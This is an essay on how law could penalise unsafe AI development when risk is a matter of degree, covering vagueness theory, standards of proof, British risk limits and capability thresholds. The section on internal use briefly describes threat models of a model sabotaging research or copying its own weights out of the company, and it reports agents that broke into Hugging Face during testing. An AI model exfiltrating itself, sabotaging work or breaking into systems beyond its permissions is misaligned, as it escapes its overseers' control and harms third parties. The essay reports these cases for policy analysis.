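# Graded safety and penalties for AI development when risk thresholds are vague

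## Why unsafe AI development is a matter of degree

Unsafe AI development is the training, testing, use or release of an artificial intelligence model at a level of risk that society does not accept. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to introduce penalties for it, ranging from fines to proposed prison terms. They are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They want to prevent harms such as cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, help with building biological weapons, and models escaping their developers' control.

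One AI project can be slightly more dangerous than another, or vastly more. But most penalties require a yes-or-no decision, because a court has to decide whether a company or its managers broke the law before it can fine or jail them. Somebody therefore has to draw a line through a range of risk that has no natural break. Lawmakers can try to make that line more precise, or they can design penalties that depend on it less.

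### Hazard, risk and safety

Engineers have settled definitions of hazard and risk, which come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, an international reference for people who draft technical standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A model that can write working attack software is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely someone is to use it to attack a hospital, for example, and on how many patients would die.

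The same guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, in light of "the current values of society". The definition therefore requires a judgement of degree. ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some risk even after its makers have worked to reduce it. They advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safe" as a promise that nothing will go wrong. They also want drafters to review the tolerable level when new technology makes better protection affordable, so a product can become unsafe without changing.

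Electropedia, the online vocabulary of one of the two bodies, applies this definition to electrical energy storage in its entry *safety* (2023) and adds a binary label. A system is in a safe state if no conditions that might lead to intolerable risk can occur, and in an unsafe state otherwise. But according to a note in the entry, people should define intolerable risk "case by case", so whether a system counts as safe depends on how they define it.

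The word "combination" in the definition of risk also leaves open how to combine probability and severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of risk, and the standard technical one in many disciplines is expected value, which is probability multiplied by severity. By that measure, a 1 in 10 chance of killing 50 people equals a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 50 million, because both give five expected deaths. Many people would not treat the two alike. Regulators in other industries also seldom rely on expected deaths alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators more often limit deaths by setting a maximum likelihood for each of several death tolls.

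### Harm before release

An AI development project goes through several stages before the model is released to the public, if it is released at all. In training, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Staff then test the model and use it inside the company, often to help build its successor.

Developers can use a model internally for a long time before its release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. During this period, a model may run without the filters that a public version carries, and it may have access to the company's code and training systems. Delaney and colleagues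 describe three risks. A malicious employee or a misbehaving model could sabotage the company's research, including the training of later models. People inside the company could use the model to carry out a large cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Someone, possibly the model itself, could also copy the weights outside the company, where the developer's safeguards no longer apply.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal-only prototype led the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A penalty that applied only to released models would not have covered that prototype. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), legal duties apply mainly when a model is released externally, although some newer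 AI laws mention internal use.

### Five projects

Imagine five AI development projects, A to E. Competent assessors have estimated each project's chance of causing an accident that kills more than 50 people. The kind of harm is the same for all five, so only its likelihood varies.

| Project | Estimated chance of the accident | True chance, if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way |
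|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 |
| D | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 to certainty |
| E | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 to certainty |

Nearly everyone would call E unsafe, and most would probably say the same of D. Few people would worry about A, and they are likely to disagree about C. E is a million times as risky as A, but a developer could run a project at any level of risk in between, and no level clearly separates safe projects from unsafe ones.

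If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100, as in the right-hand column, even the ranking is uncertain. A might actually be ten times as dangerous as C. We can be certain only that A is safer than D and E, and that B is safer than E and no more dangerous than D.

### Degree, vagueness, uncertainty and disagreement

People who argue about whether a project like C is unsafe may be arguing about any of four things, and the remedies differ.

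Degree means how much risk there is. D carries 100 times the risk of C, and would do so even if assessors made no mistakes and all citizens held the same values. Legislators already regulate things that vary by degree, such as driving speeds and drug doses, by choosing a number.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Even if the assessors knew for certain that C's chance was exactly 1 in 10,000, a competent speaker of English might still be unable to say whether C was "unsafe". (Philosophers dispute whether a hidden boundary exists in such cases.) A legislature can remove much of this vagueness by defining the term. If a statute counts a project as unsafe when the chance is 1 in 1,000 or higher, then C is lawful at exactly 1 in 10,000. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because it treats chances of 1 in 999 and 1 in 1,001 as different in kind.

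However precisely a statute is worded, the true chance remains uncertain. If the line is 1 in 1,000 and estimates may be off by a factor of 100, C and D could each lie on either side. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but large errors are plausible. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable because past incidents supply little data, so assessors rely on models and expert opinion, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that engineers can treat a component's failure rate as known if it has a long record of use, whereas estimates for a new type of component are experts' guesses. Frontier models resemble the new component. Better tests and better records of near misses would narrow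 the ranges in the table, but they would not make the meaning of "unsafe" more precise.

People still disagree when the words are precise and the facts are known, because they weigh harms, benefits and caution differently. Someone who expects a model to speed up cancer research may tolerate a risk that a neighbour finds outrageous. Regulators of older industries disagree too. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, 1 in 1 million is acceptable, while under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in 1 billion is unacceptable. A yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limit but 100 times the Swiss one. The activities differ, so part of the gap may reflect what protection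 costs in each case. More data about accidents would not close a gap that comes from values, so somebody with the authority to set a limit has to choose one.

### The yes-or-no finding

Courts treat a legal standard as either applying to a case or not applying, which the legal philosopher Paes (2026) calls juridical bivalence in *Juridical Bivalence and The Rule of Law*. A defendant is guilty or not guilty, liable or not liable. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-care case, Lord Hoffmann called the law "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". A judge cannot rule that a disputed event might have happened. If the judge cannot decide whether it did, the party with the burden of proof loses. A civil judge who is 60 per cent convinced that a company broke its duty therefore imposes the full fine, not 60 per cent of it.

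Once a court has found someone guilty or liable, it can fit the sentence to the gravity of the crime, or the damages to the size of the loss. Paes calls this juridical gradience. Without it, minor crimes can be punished as harshly as serious ones. England's Black Act of 1723, for example, prescribed death both for maliciously cutting down an orchard tree and for shooting at a person. Paes would like less all-or-nothing decision-making in law, but argues that no legal system could drop the yes-or-no step entirely, since a norm that neither applies nor fails to apply cannot bind anyone. For AI developers, this means that a fine could rise smoothly with the danger, but a court would still have to decide whether any fine was due.

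Degree can also matter earlier, when a court is trying to prevent harm. In the UK Supreme Court's *In re S-B (Children)* (2009), another child-care case, the judges held that past facts must be proved on the balance of probabilities, that is, shown to be more likely than not. A predicted harm need only be likely enough to justify stepping in, and the graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be. A court can act immediately on a smaller chance that a child will die than that the child will miss school. Courts do not have to reason about AI models this way, but the reasoning fits an order to stop training more naturally than a punishment for having trained.

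### Penalties and the proof they need

Legislators can choose among sanctions that differ in what the state or the claimant must show. The standards below are the usual ones in the United States, where the balance of probabilities is called "preponderance of the evidence."

| Penalty | Effect | What the other side must show | Usual standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | The company pays the state | Breach of a duty, often without any harm | Preponderance of the evidence |
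| Injunction | A court orders the company to stop or change something | Usually a real prospect of future harm | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Damages | The company compensates its victims | Actual harm, and a causal link to the company | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Criminal sentence | Prison, or a criminal fine | Every element of the offence, usually including a guilty state of mind | Beyond reasonable doubt |
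| Dissolution | The company ceases to exist | Whatever the statute requires | Depends on whether the statute is civil or criminal |

Damages are poorly suited to risk that has not yet hurt anyone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court rejected claims by 6,332 people whose credit files contained misleading alerts that no potential creditor had received during the period at issue. The Court accepted that a material risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction, but not, on its own, a claim for damages in federal court. The odds are nine to one against Project E causing an accident, and if it causes none, its developer would owe nothing to the people it had endangered.

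The standard of proof matters as much as the choice of penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that such standards divide the risk of a mistaken verdict between the parties. Under the preponderance standard, they share it about equally. In criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt, society bears nearly all of it. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between the two. Courts use it for some accusations of fraud and for deportation, and the justices required it in this case before Texas could commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. They doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because the answer depended on expert interpretation and not on "specific, knowable facts". The case concerned treatment, not punishment, so it does not justify a lower standard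 for AI crimes, but it suggests that prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a model was dangerous.

The five projects show how much the standard of proof can matter. If the statutory line stays at 1 in 1,000, and the true chance is equally likely to lie in any tenfold band of a project's range in the table, C is 25 per cent likely to be unlawful, because one of its four bands is above the line. The figure is 75 per cent for D and 100 per cent for E. A civil court would fine D and E and clear C. A criminal court could convict only over E, even though the best estimate for D is ten times the legal limit.

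Safety engineers, unlike criminal courts, prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. An airline that suspects an engine fault delays the flight because a needless delay does far less harm than a crash, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. The same evidence about project D could therefore be strong enough to justify halting it but too weak to justify imprisoning anyone for it.

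The most severe proposal so far combines heavy penalties with vague terms. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, not yet law, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which Gizmodo explained as forced shutdown and legal dissolution. The summary gives no standard of proof. Under one of its two definitions, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A company's existence could therefore depend on how broad that range must be and how easy the modification must be.

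## Vagueness and the search for a sharp line

A court applying the Sanders and Casar bill would have to decide how many abilities make a "broad range". Philosophers have argued about questions like this for more than two thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle, named after the Greek word for heap, to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so apparently a million grains do not make a heap either.

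### From project A to project E

The same argument applies to the five AI projects. Suppose everyone knows exactly how likely each project is to kill more than 50 people, so the only doubt is about the word "unsafe".

1. Project A, with a chance of 1 in 10 million, is not unsafe.
2. If a project is not unsafe, a project whose chance is 1 per cent higher is not unsafe either.
3. Starting from A, 1,389 increases of 1 per cent are enough to reach E's chance of 1 in 10.
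4. Therefore, E is not unsafe.

The conclusion is absurd, but few people would reject premise 1, and premise 3 is arithmetic. That leaves premise 2, which relies on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that if a vague word applies to one thing, it seems to apply to anything only slightly different. Anyone who denies premise 2 must accept that somewhere in the series a 1 per cent increase in risk, such as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,901, makes a project unsafe. If 1 per cent seems too large a step, the argument also works with steps of 0.001 per cent, though it then needs about 1.4 million of them.

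The argument also works in reverse. E is unsafe, and a reduction of 1 per cent never seems to make an unsafe project safe, so A must be unsafe too. People could therefore use the same puzzle to argue for permitting every project or banning every project.

Companies could fall into this reasoning without noticing. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the encyclopedia, describes a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate makes. Similarly, a company that compares each new model only with the previous one, and finds it barely riskier, could approve every model on the way from A to E.

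### Three replies

Most philosophers reject premise 2, or at least deny that it is completely true, but they disagree about why. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular theories: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, believe that a sharp line exists but that nobody can find it, though they admit this sounds implausible. On Williamson's account, the line for a vague word depends on how people use it, and nobody could survey all that use or work out how it fixes the line. We can know that a project is unsafe only if projects very slightly less risky are unsafe too; otherwise, a correct answer is just luck. The developer of a borderline project therefore either breaks a law against unsafe projects or doesn't, which suits courts because they have to choose between two verdicts. But neither the developer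 nor the judge can know which is true, so if prosecutors have to prove that a project was unsafe, they should lose every borderline case.

Supervaluationists think people have never settled exactly what a vague word means. There are many acceptable ways to make it precise, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose we could acceptably draw the line for "unsafe" anywhere above 1 in 10 million, up to and including 1 in 100. Wherever we draw it, D and E are unsafe and A is not. Whether B and C are unsafe depends on where we draw it, so "C is unsafe" is neither true nor false. If criminal courts followed this theory, they would convict a developer only if that developer was guilty on every acceptable line, and C's developer would go free. Defence lawyers would then try to widen the range. If they persuaded a court that 1 in 50 was also acceptable, D's developer would go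 free as well.

Supervaluationism has the strange consequence that there is a first unsafe project in the series, but we can never truly say of any particular project that it is the first. Every acceptable way of drawing the line makes some project the first unsafe one, but that project is not the same on every line.

Degree theorists say that truth itself comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Many of them use a fuzzy membership function, a formula that gives each thing a number between 0 and 1 for how well a word fits it. For example, if *p* is a project's chance of causing the accident, its degree of unsafety could be:

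(log₁₀ *p* + 7) ÷ 5

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. C's chance is 1 in 10,000, which has a logarithm of −4, so C is unsafe to degree 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The degree rises by 0.2 each time the chance grows tenfold, until it reaches 1 at D.

| Project | Chance of the accident | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degree theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | Not unsafe | Not unsafe | Unsafe to degree 0 |
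| B | 1 in 1 million | Unsafe or not, but nobody can know which | Neither | Unsafe to degree 0.2 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | Unsafe or not, but nobody can know which | Neither | Unsafe to degree 0.6 |
| D | 1 in 100 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe to degree 1 |
| E | 1 in 10 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe to degree 1 |

The degree theory explains why premise 2 is so tempting. With this function, a 1 per cent increase in the chance raises the degree of unsafety by less than 0.001. In a standard fuzzy logic, if the second half of an if-then statement is slightly less true than the first, the whole statement falls short of complete truth by only that difference, so each step of the argument is more than 99.9 per cent true. But the small losses add up, and after about 1,157 steps the series reaches D, where "this project is not unsafe" has gone from completely true to completely false.

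Critics ask where the numbers come from. If the scale reached 1 at a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, C's degree would be 0.75. If it started from 0 at B instead of A, C's degree would be 0.5. The meaning of "unsafe" doesn't favour any of these scales. Real projects also differ in more than one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where there may be no answer to which is redder. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether a highly capable model behind strong security is more unsafe than a weaker model that anyone could steal.

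### The edges of the borderline region

D is a clear case in all three columns of the table. But if D is clearly unsafe at 1 in 100, a project at 1 in 101 can hardly be a borderline case. The borderline region itself has borderline cases, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning either. A theory that sorts projects into "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe" therefore needs two sharp lines, which are as hard to find as the original one.

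Legislators face the same difficulty if they punish only "clearly unsafe" projects. Lawyers would stop arguing about C and start arguing about projects slightly safer than D. The change could still be worthwhile, because the developers facing an unpredictable verdict would be running much greater risks.

### Vagueness in the law

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote about a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that in the penumbra judges cannot deduce an answer from the rule, so they have to consider what the law ought to achieve. A ban on unsafe AI projects would have E in its core and C in its penumbra.

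The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that vagueness is a feature of law itself, not only of the language legislators use. Precise drafting can reduce vagueness but cannot eliminate it. Endicott applies a version of the heap argument to car tyres, since there is no exact amount of wear at which a tyre becomes "bald". European lawmakers reduced this vagueness by setting a minimum tread depth of 1.6 millimetres.

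A law with an exact limit still operates alongside other legal rules that may be vague. Endicott (2021), in *Notes to Law and Language*, notes that in a legal system with a general defence of necessity, the defence applies to a new crime even if legislators never mention it. Suppose legislators banned training runs above an exact size. A developer could break the limit and plead necessity, perhaps because it needed the model to stop a cyberattack, and the court would have to decide how serious the emergency had to be.

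Some lawyers worry that vague law undermines the rule of law, the ideal that officials apply known rules instead of their own preferences. An earlier thesis, *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997), accepts that courts often cannot decide cases just by giving effect to the law and cannot always treat like cases alike. But judges have a separate duty to resolve disputes that the law leaves open. So a judge would still have to decide C's case, although another judge could reasonably decide it the other way.

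In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, Jeremy Waldron (2011), another legal philosopher, defends vague standards more positively. He discusses a 1917 Ohio case about a law that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. A numerical limit gives drivers a maximum speed, whereas a standard requires them to work out what speed is appropriate in the circumstances, such as fog or children near the road. Waldron thinks both kinds of law guide people and respect their ability to think for themselves. A standard could likewise suit AI developers, who know more about their models than legislators do.

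Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, adds that laws using value terms work best when there is good reason to expect citizens to apply those terms in the same way as police officers and judges. Drivers and traffic police share decades of experience with roads, but AI developers and regulators have little shared experience of catastrophic accidents. By Waldron's test, "unsafe" is currently a poor standard for projects like C, though it could improve as developers and regulators gain experience.

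### Whether a just penalty needs a sharp line

A developer facing punishment might argue that justice requires a relevant difference between the people we punish and those we don't. The developer could add that no sharp line separates safe projects from unsafe ones, so any line we draw will separate two almost identical projects, and no penalty for unsafe development can be just.

This argument fails because it would also rule out penalties for dangerous driving and child neglect, which are matters of degree too. The philosophy paper *Vague Value* describes someone who can save either a friend or a group of strangers. It seems permissible to choose the friend over a few strangers but not over very many, and 13 is a borderline case. Nobody concludes from this that it would be fine to let a million strangers die. Similarly, E is unsafe and A is not, however we classify C, and a court can punish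 E's developer without knowing where the line is.

Legislators can also choose a line and publish it. The choice between nearby numbers, such as a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,001, would be arbitrary, but they would have excellent reasons to prefer either to 1 in 2. A developer whose project is just over a published limit knew the limit and could have stayed below it. That can justify some penalty, but hardly a jump from no penalty to 20 years in prison.

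The argument is much stronger if the law says only "unsafe" and the case is borderline. C's managers could not have known that they were breaking the law, and prison would be a harsh penalty when it is an open question whether "unsafe" applies. The US Constitution also limits the use of vague terms in criminal law.

### 60 per cent unsafe and 60 per cent likely to be guilty

If C is unsafe to degree 0.6, it may seem natural to give its developer 60 per cent of the penalty. Kolber (2016) observes in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* that criminal law often relies on all-or-nothing findings, and scaling penalties this way would soften them. With a full fine of $100 million, A's developer would pay nothing, B's $20 million, C's $60 million, and D's and E's $100 million each.

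These fines would match the danger poorly. C would pay 60 per cent of D's fine for creating 1 per cent of D's risk, while E would pay no more than D despite being ten times as likely to cause the accident. C's fine would also range from $50 million to $75 million under the alternative scales above. A membership function measures how well a word fits, which is the wrong basis for a fine. Legislators who want penalties to vary smoothly should tie them to the risk itself or to the developer's fault.

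C's degree of 0.6 is different from a 60 per cent chance of guilt. Suppose the law sets an exact line, and the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a project crossed it. Better evidence would move that probability towards 0 or 100 per cent, but it would not change C's degree.

Courts once adjusted punishment to the strength of the evidence. *Conviction Without Conviction* (Fisher, 2012) describes how medieval courts in England and on the Continent required two witnesses for "full proof" of a serious crime. A single witness could amount to "half proof", for which courts imposed a milder sanction. In modern criminal courts, doubts that remain after a conviction are not supposed to affect the sentence.

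Fisher argues for several grades of conviction. For the most serious crimes, guilt on the balance of probabilities might lead only to a fine, and clear and convincing evidence to a prison term shorter than life. Proof beyond reasonable doubt could bring life imprisonment, and courts would reserve the maximum penalty, such as death, for cases with no doubt. *Half the Guilt* (Fisher, 2021) gives a deterrence argument for such a scheme. Offenders are often risk-seeking, so a higher chance of a smaller punishment may deter them more than a lower chance of a larger one.

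The main objection is that courts would knowingly punish more innocent people. The US Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element of a crime, so American legislators could not create a lower grade of criminal conviction. They can come close with civil penalties. As Fisher points out, a civil judgment against someone whom a criminal court has acquitted works like a halfway conviction. In project D's case, where the evidence was too weak for a criminal conviction, a civil fine would already match the penalty to the strength of the evidence.

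### How common borderline cases are

Researchers have tried to sort ordinary business software into the risk classes of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones. Researchers have not measured how many frontier AI projects are borderline.

The best-known attempt, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), dates from March 2023, when legislators were still negotiating the law. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, examined 106 AI systems for company departments such as marketing and human resources. The researchers asked whether each system met the draft law's definition of AI, fell within its scope, was banned, and was high-risk. They classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42, or 40 per cent, were unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore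 have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

Seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear cases, compared with only one of the 14 in marketing and sales. Some of the doubt came from vagueness. For instance, systems that allocate tasks to workers counted as high-risk, but the researchers could not tell where recommending work ended and allocating it began. In other cases, they did not know whether a European or a national definition of "critical infrastructure" applied, which legislators could settle by naming one. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which includes these systems, also attributes some of the unclear results to missing information. The share of vague cases was therefore probably below 40 per cent.

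In 2026, after the Act had become law, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* examined 628 German AI startups and could not classify 69 of them, or 11 per cent. One made software that predicts battery performance, which could be high-risk if it also served a safety function. The drop from 40 to 11 per cent does not show that the law had become much clearer, because the later study looked at different companies and used a different method. Five language models voted on each product, and human reviewers checked the result. If a reviewer disagreed with the models, the reviewers discussed the case and chose the "most reasonable" class, which would have hidden some borderline cases.

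People who work with AI systems find the classification difficult too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not*, gave employees of a large industrial company an online tool that led them through the Act's questions. Of the 67 who used it without supervision, 21 had difficulty with some questions. In an earlier round with 11 other employees, the term "safety component" was especially difficult. The Act defines it differently than the EU's machinery rules do, and even people who used the right definition struggled to apply it to their own products.

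The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the guidelines do not change the law, but they offer the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply it, with examples from various sectors. The examples give companies a good idea of whether a product is high-risk if it closely matches one of them, but companies still have to guess about products that fall between two examples.

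## Risk thresholds stated as probabilities and capabilities

Legislators could set a numerical limit on risk instead of banning "unsafe" development. Unlike official examples, a number applies to every product. Such a limit, called a risk threshold, specifies a likelihood and a severity, such as a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people.

Regulators in older industries have used probability limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour, according to Koessler and colleagues. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year at that limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. Nuclear regulators set their limits per year of reactor operation. For AI models, Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring risk over 12 months, which fits the business cycle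 but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Regulators also have to decide which harms to add together. The US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. It now has one combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI law limited each kind of attack separately, a developer could stay just under every limit while the total risk was several times higher.

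Many of the dangers, such as criminal attacks on hospital computers, existed before AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a model adds. But they find it unclear what to compare the model with. If the comparison is a world where rivals' models are already available, each developer can justify behaving recklessly by saying that its competitors will too.

### The British limits

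The best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so, and noted in the guidelines that the use of "tolerable" for industrial risk was new. It later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, after a public consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

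The limits apply to one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Risk to a worker | Risk to a member of the public | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep it there |

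The middle region is so wide that a factory worker's risk can vary by a factor of 1,000 within it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in this region is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. So even a regulator with exact numbers relies on judgement in most disputed cases.

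According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, HSE set the upper limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because that was roughly the risk that miners, quarry workers, demolition crews and deep-sea fishermen already faced. Risktec considers this limit lenient for oil and gas plants, where typical risks are lower.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception. They used airline statistics to calculate how much benefit society receives for each death it accepts, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and then applied that ratio to ships. This method could badly underestimate the benefits of AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a developer's revenue.

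### The five projects against the limits

HSE's limits for individuals apply to the chance that a particular person dies, while the figures for projects A to E are the chance of an accident, so the limits do not apply to them directly. We can convert the figures by assuming that each is a yearly chance and that the accident would kill 50 people in a town of 10,000. Each resident would then have a 1 in 200 chance of dying if the accident happened.

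HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at once be considered intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE wrote this limit for major industrial sites, but it fits the five projects closely.

| Project | Yearly chance of the accident | Yearly risk to each resident | Region for the public | Chance compared with the 50-death limit |
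|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 billion | Broadly acceptable | 1/2,000 of the limit |
| B | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million | Broadly acceptable | 1/200 of the limit |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million | Broadly acceptable | Half the limit |
| D | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable | 50 times the limit |
| E | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | Unacceptable | 500 times the limit |

D could be tolerable for each resident and still be far over the limit for disasters. The difference grows if the victims could be anywhere. If the 50 deaths were spread at random over 8 billion people, even E would give each person a risk of only 1 in 1.6 billion a year, well inside the broadly acceptable region. Frontier models are available worldwide, so legislators would need to limit the probability of the accident itself, because a law that limited only individual risk would permit all five projects.

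Other countries would set that limit differently. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the acceptable chance falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100. At 50 deaths, the limit is 1 in 2.5 million. Only A would pass, and C, which is at half the British limit, would be at 250 times the Dutch one.

### The benzene decision

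American judges have also had to decide how much risk a safety law can rule out. In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a decision by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. According to *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), a summary by the law reporter ELR, the Court called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best", though sufficient to support the old limit.

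The appeal court had ruled that the statute did not let OSHA pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs", as quoted by FindLaw. Justice Stevens agreed that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering these activities unsafe. He wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices who supported the outcome but not a majority of the Court. On this reading, a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm, and OSHA must find such a risk before it can regulate.

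Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, a reasonable person might well call it significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to judge the risks in between.

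OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but the plurality did not require anything close to scientific certainty and allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions. OSHA's *Identification, Classification and Regulation of Potential Occupational Carcinogens; Conforming Deletions* (1981) then removed parts of the agency's general policy on cancer-causing chemicals so that officials would consider how significant a risk was. The case was about writing a rule, not punishing a company. It supports using rough estimates to set limits for AI developers, but a prosecutor would need stronger evidence to prove that a developer had exceeded one.

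### From a risk threshold to a safeguard

In most industries, a company estimates the risk before a major decision and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for developers to depend on this method alone. They recommend that developers do most of the estimating in advance, to decide which model abilities call for which safeguards. The following example uses invented numbers to show how that could work.

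1. **Set the risk threshold.** A regulator accepts at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year that someone uses the model in a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.
2. **Build a risk model.** This is a map of the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. Assessors estimate that two would-be attackers a year would use the model and that, without it, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.
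3. **Derive the capability threshold.** The extra risk reaches the limit if the model raises each attacker's chance to 1.5 in 10,000. A model that raised it to 10 in 10,000 would add 18 in 10,000 in total, or 18 times the limit.
4. **Choose the safeguards.** If filters and monitoring stopped 95 per cent of this misuse, the extra risk would fall to 0.9 in 10,000, just under the limit.

Staff can then test what a model can do, which is much easier than estimating how many deaths it might cause. But if the original estimates are wrong and 20 attackers would use the model instead of two, the same safeguards would leave the risk at about nine times the limit, even though the model's test results would be the same.

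Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that disaster is. This can make capability thresholds too strict. For example, a model that could help terrorists may pose little risk if none of them can get access to it.

### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

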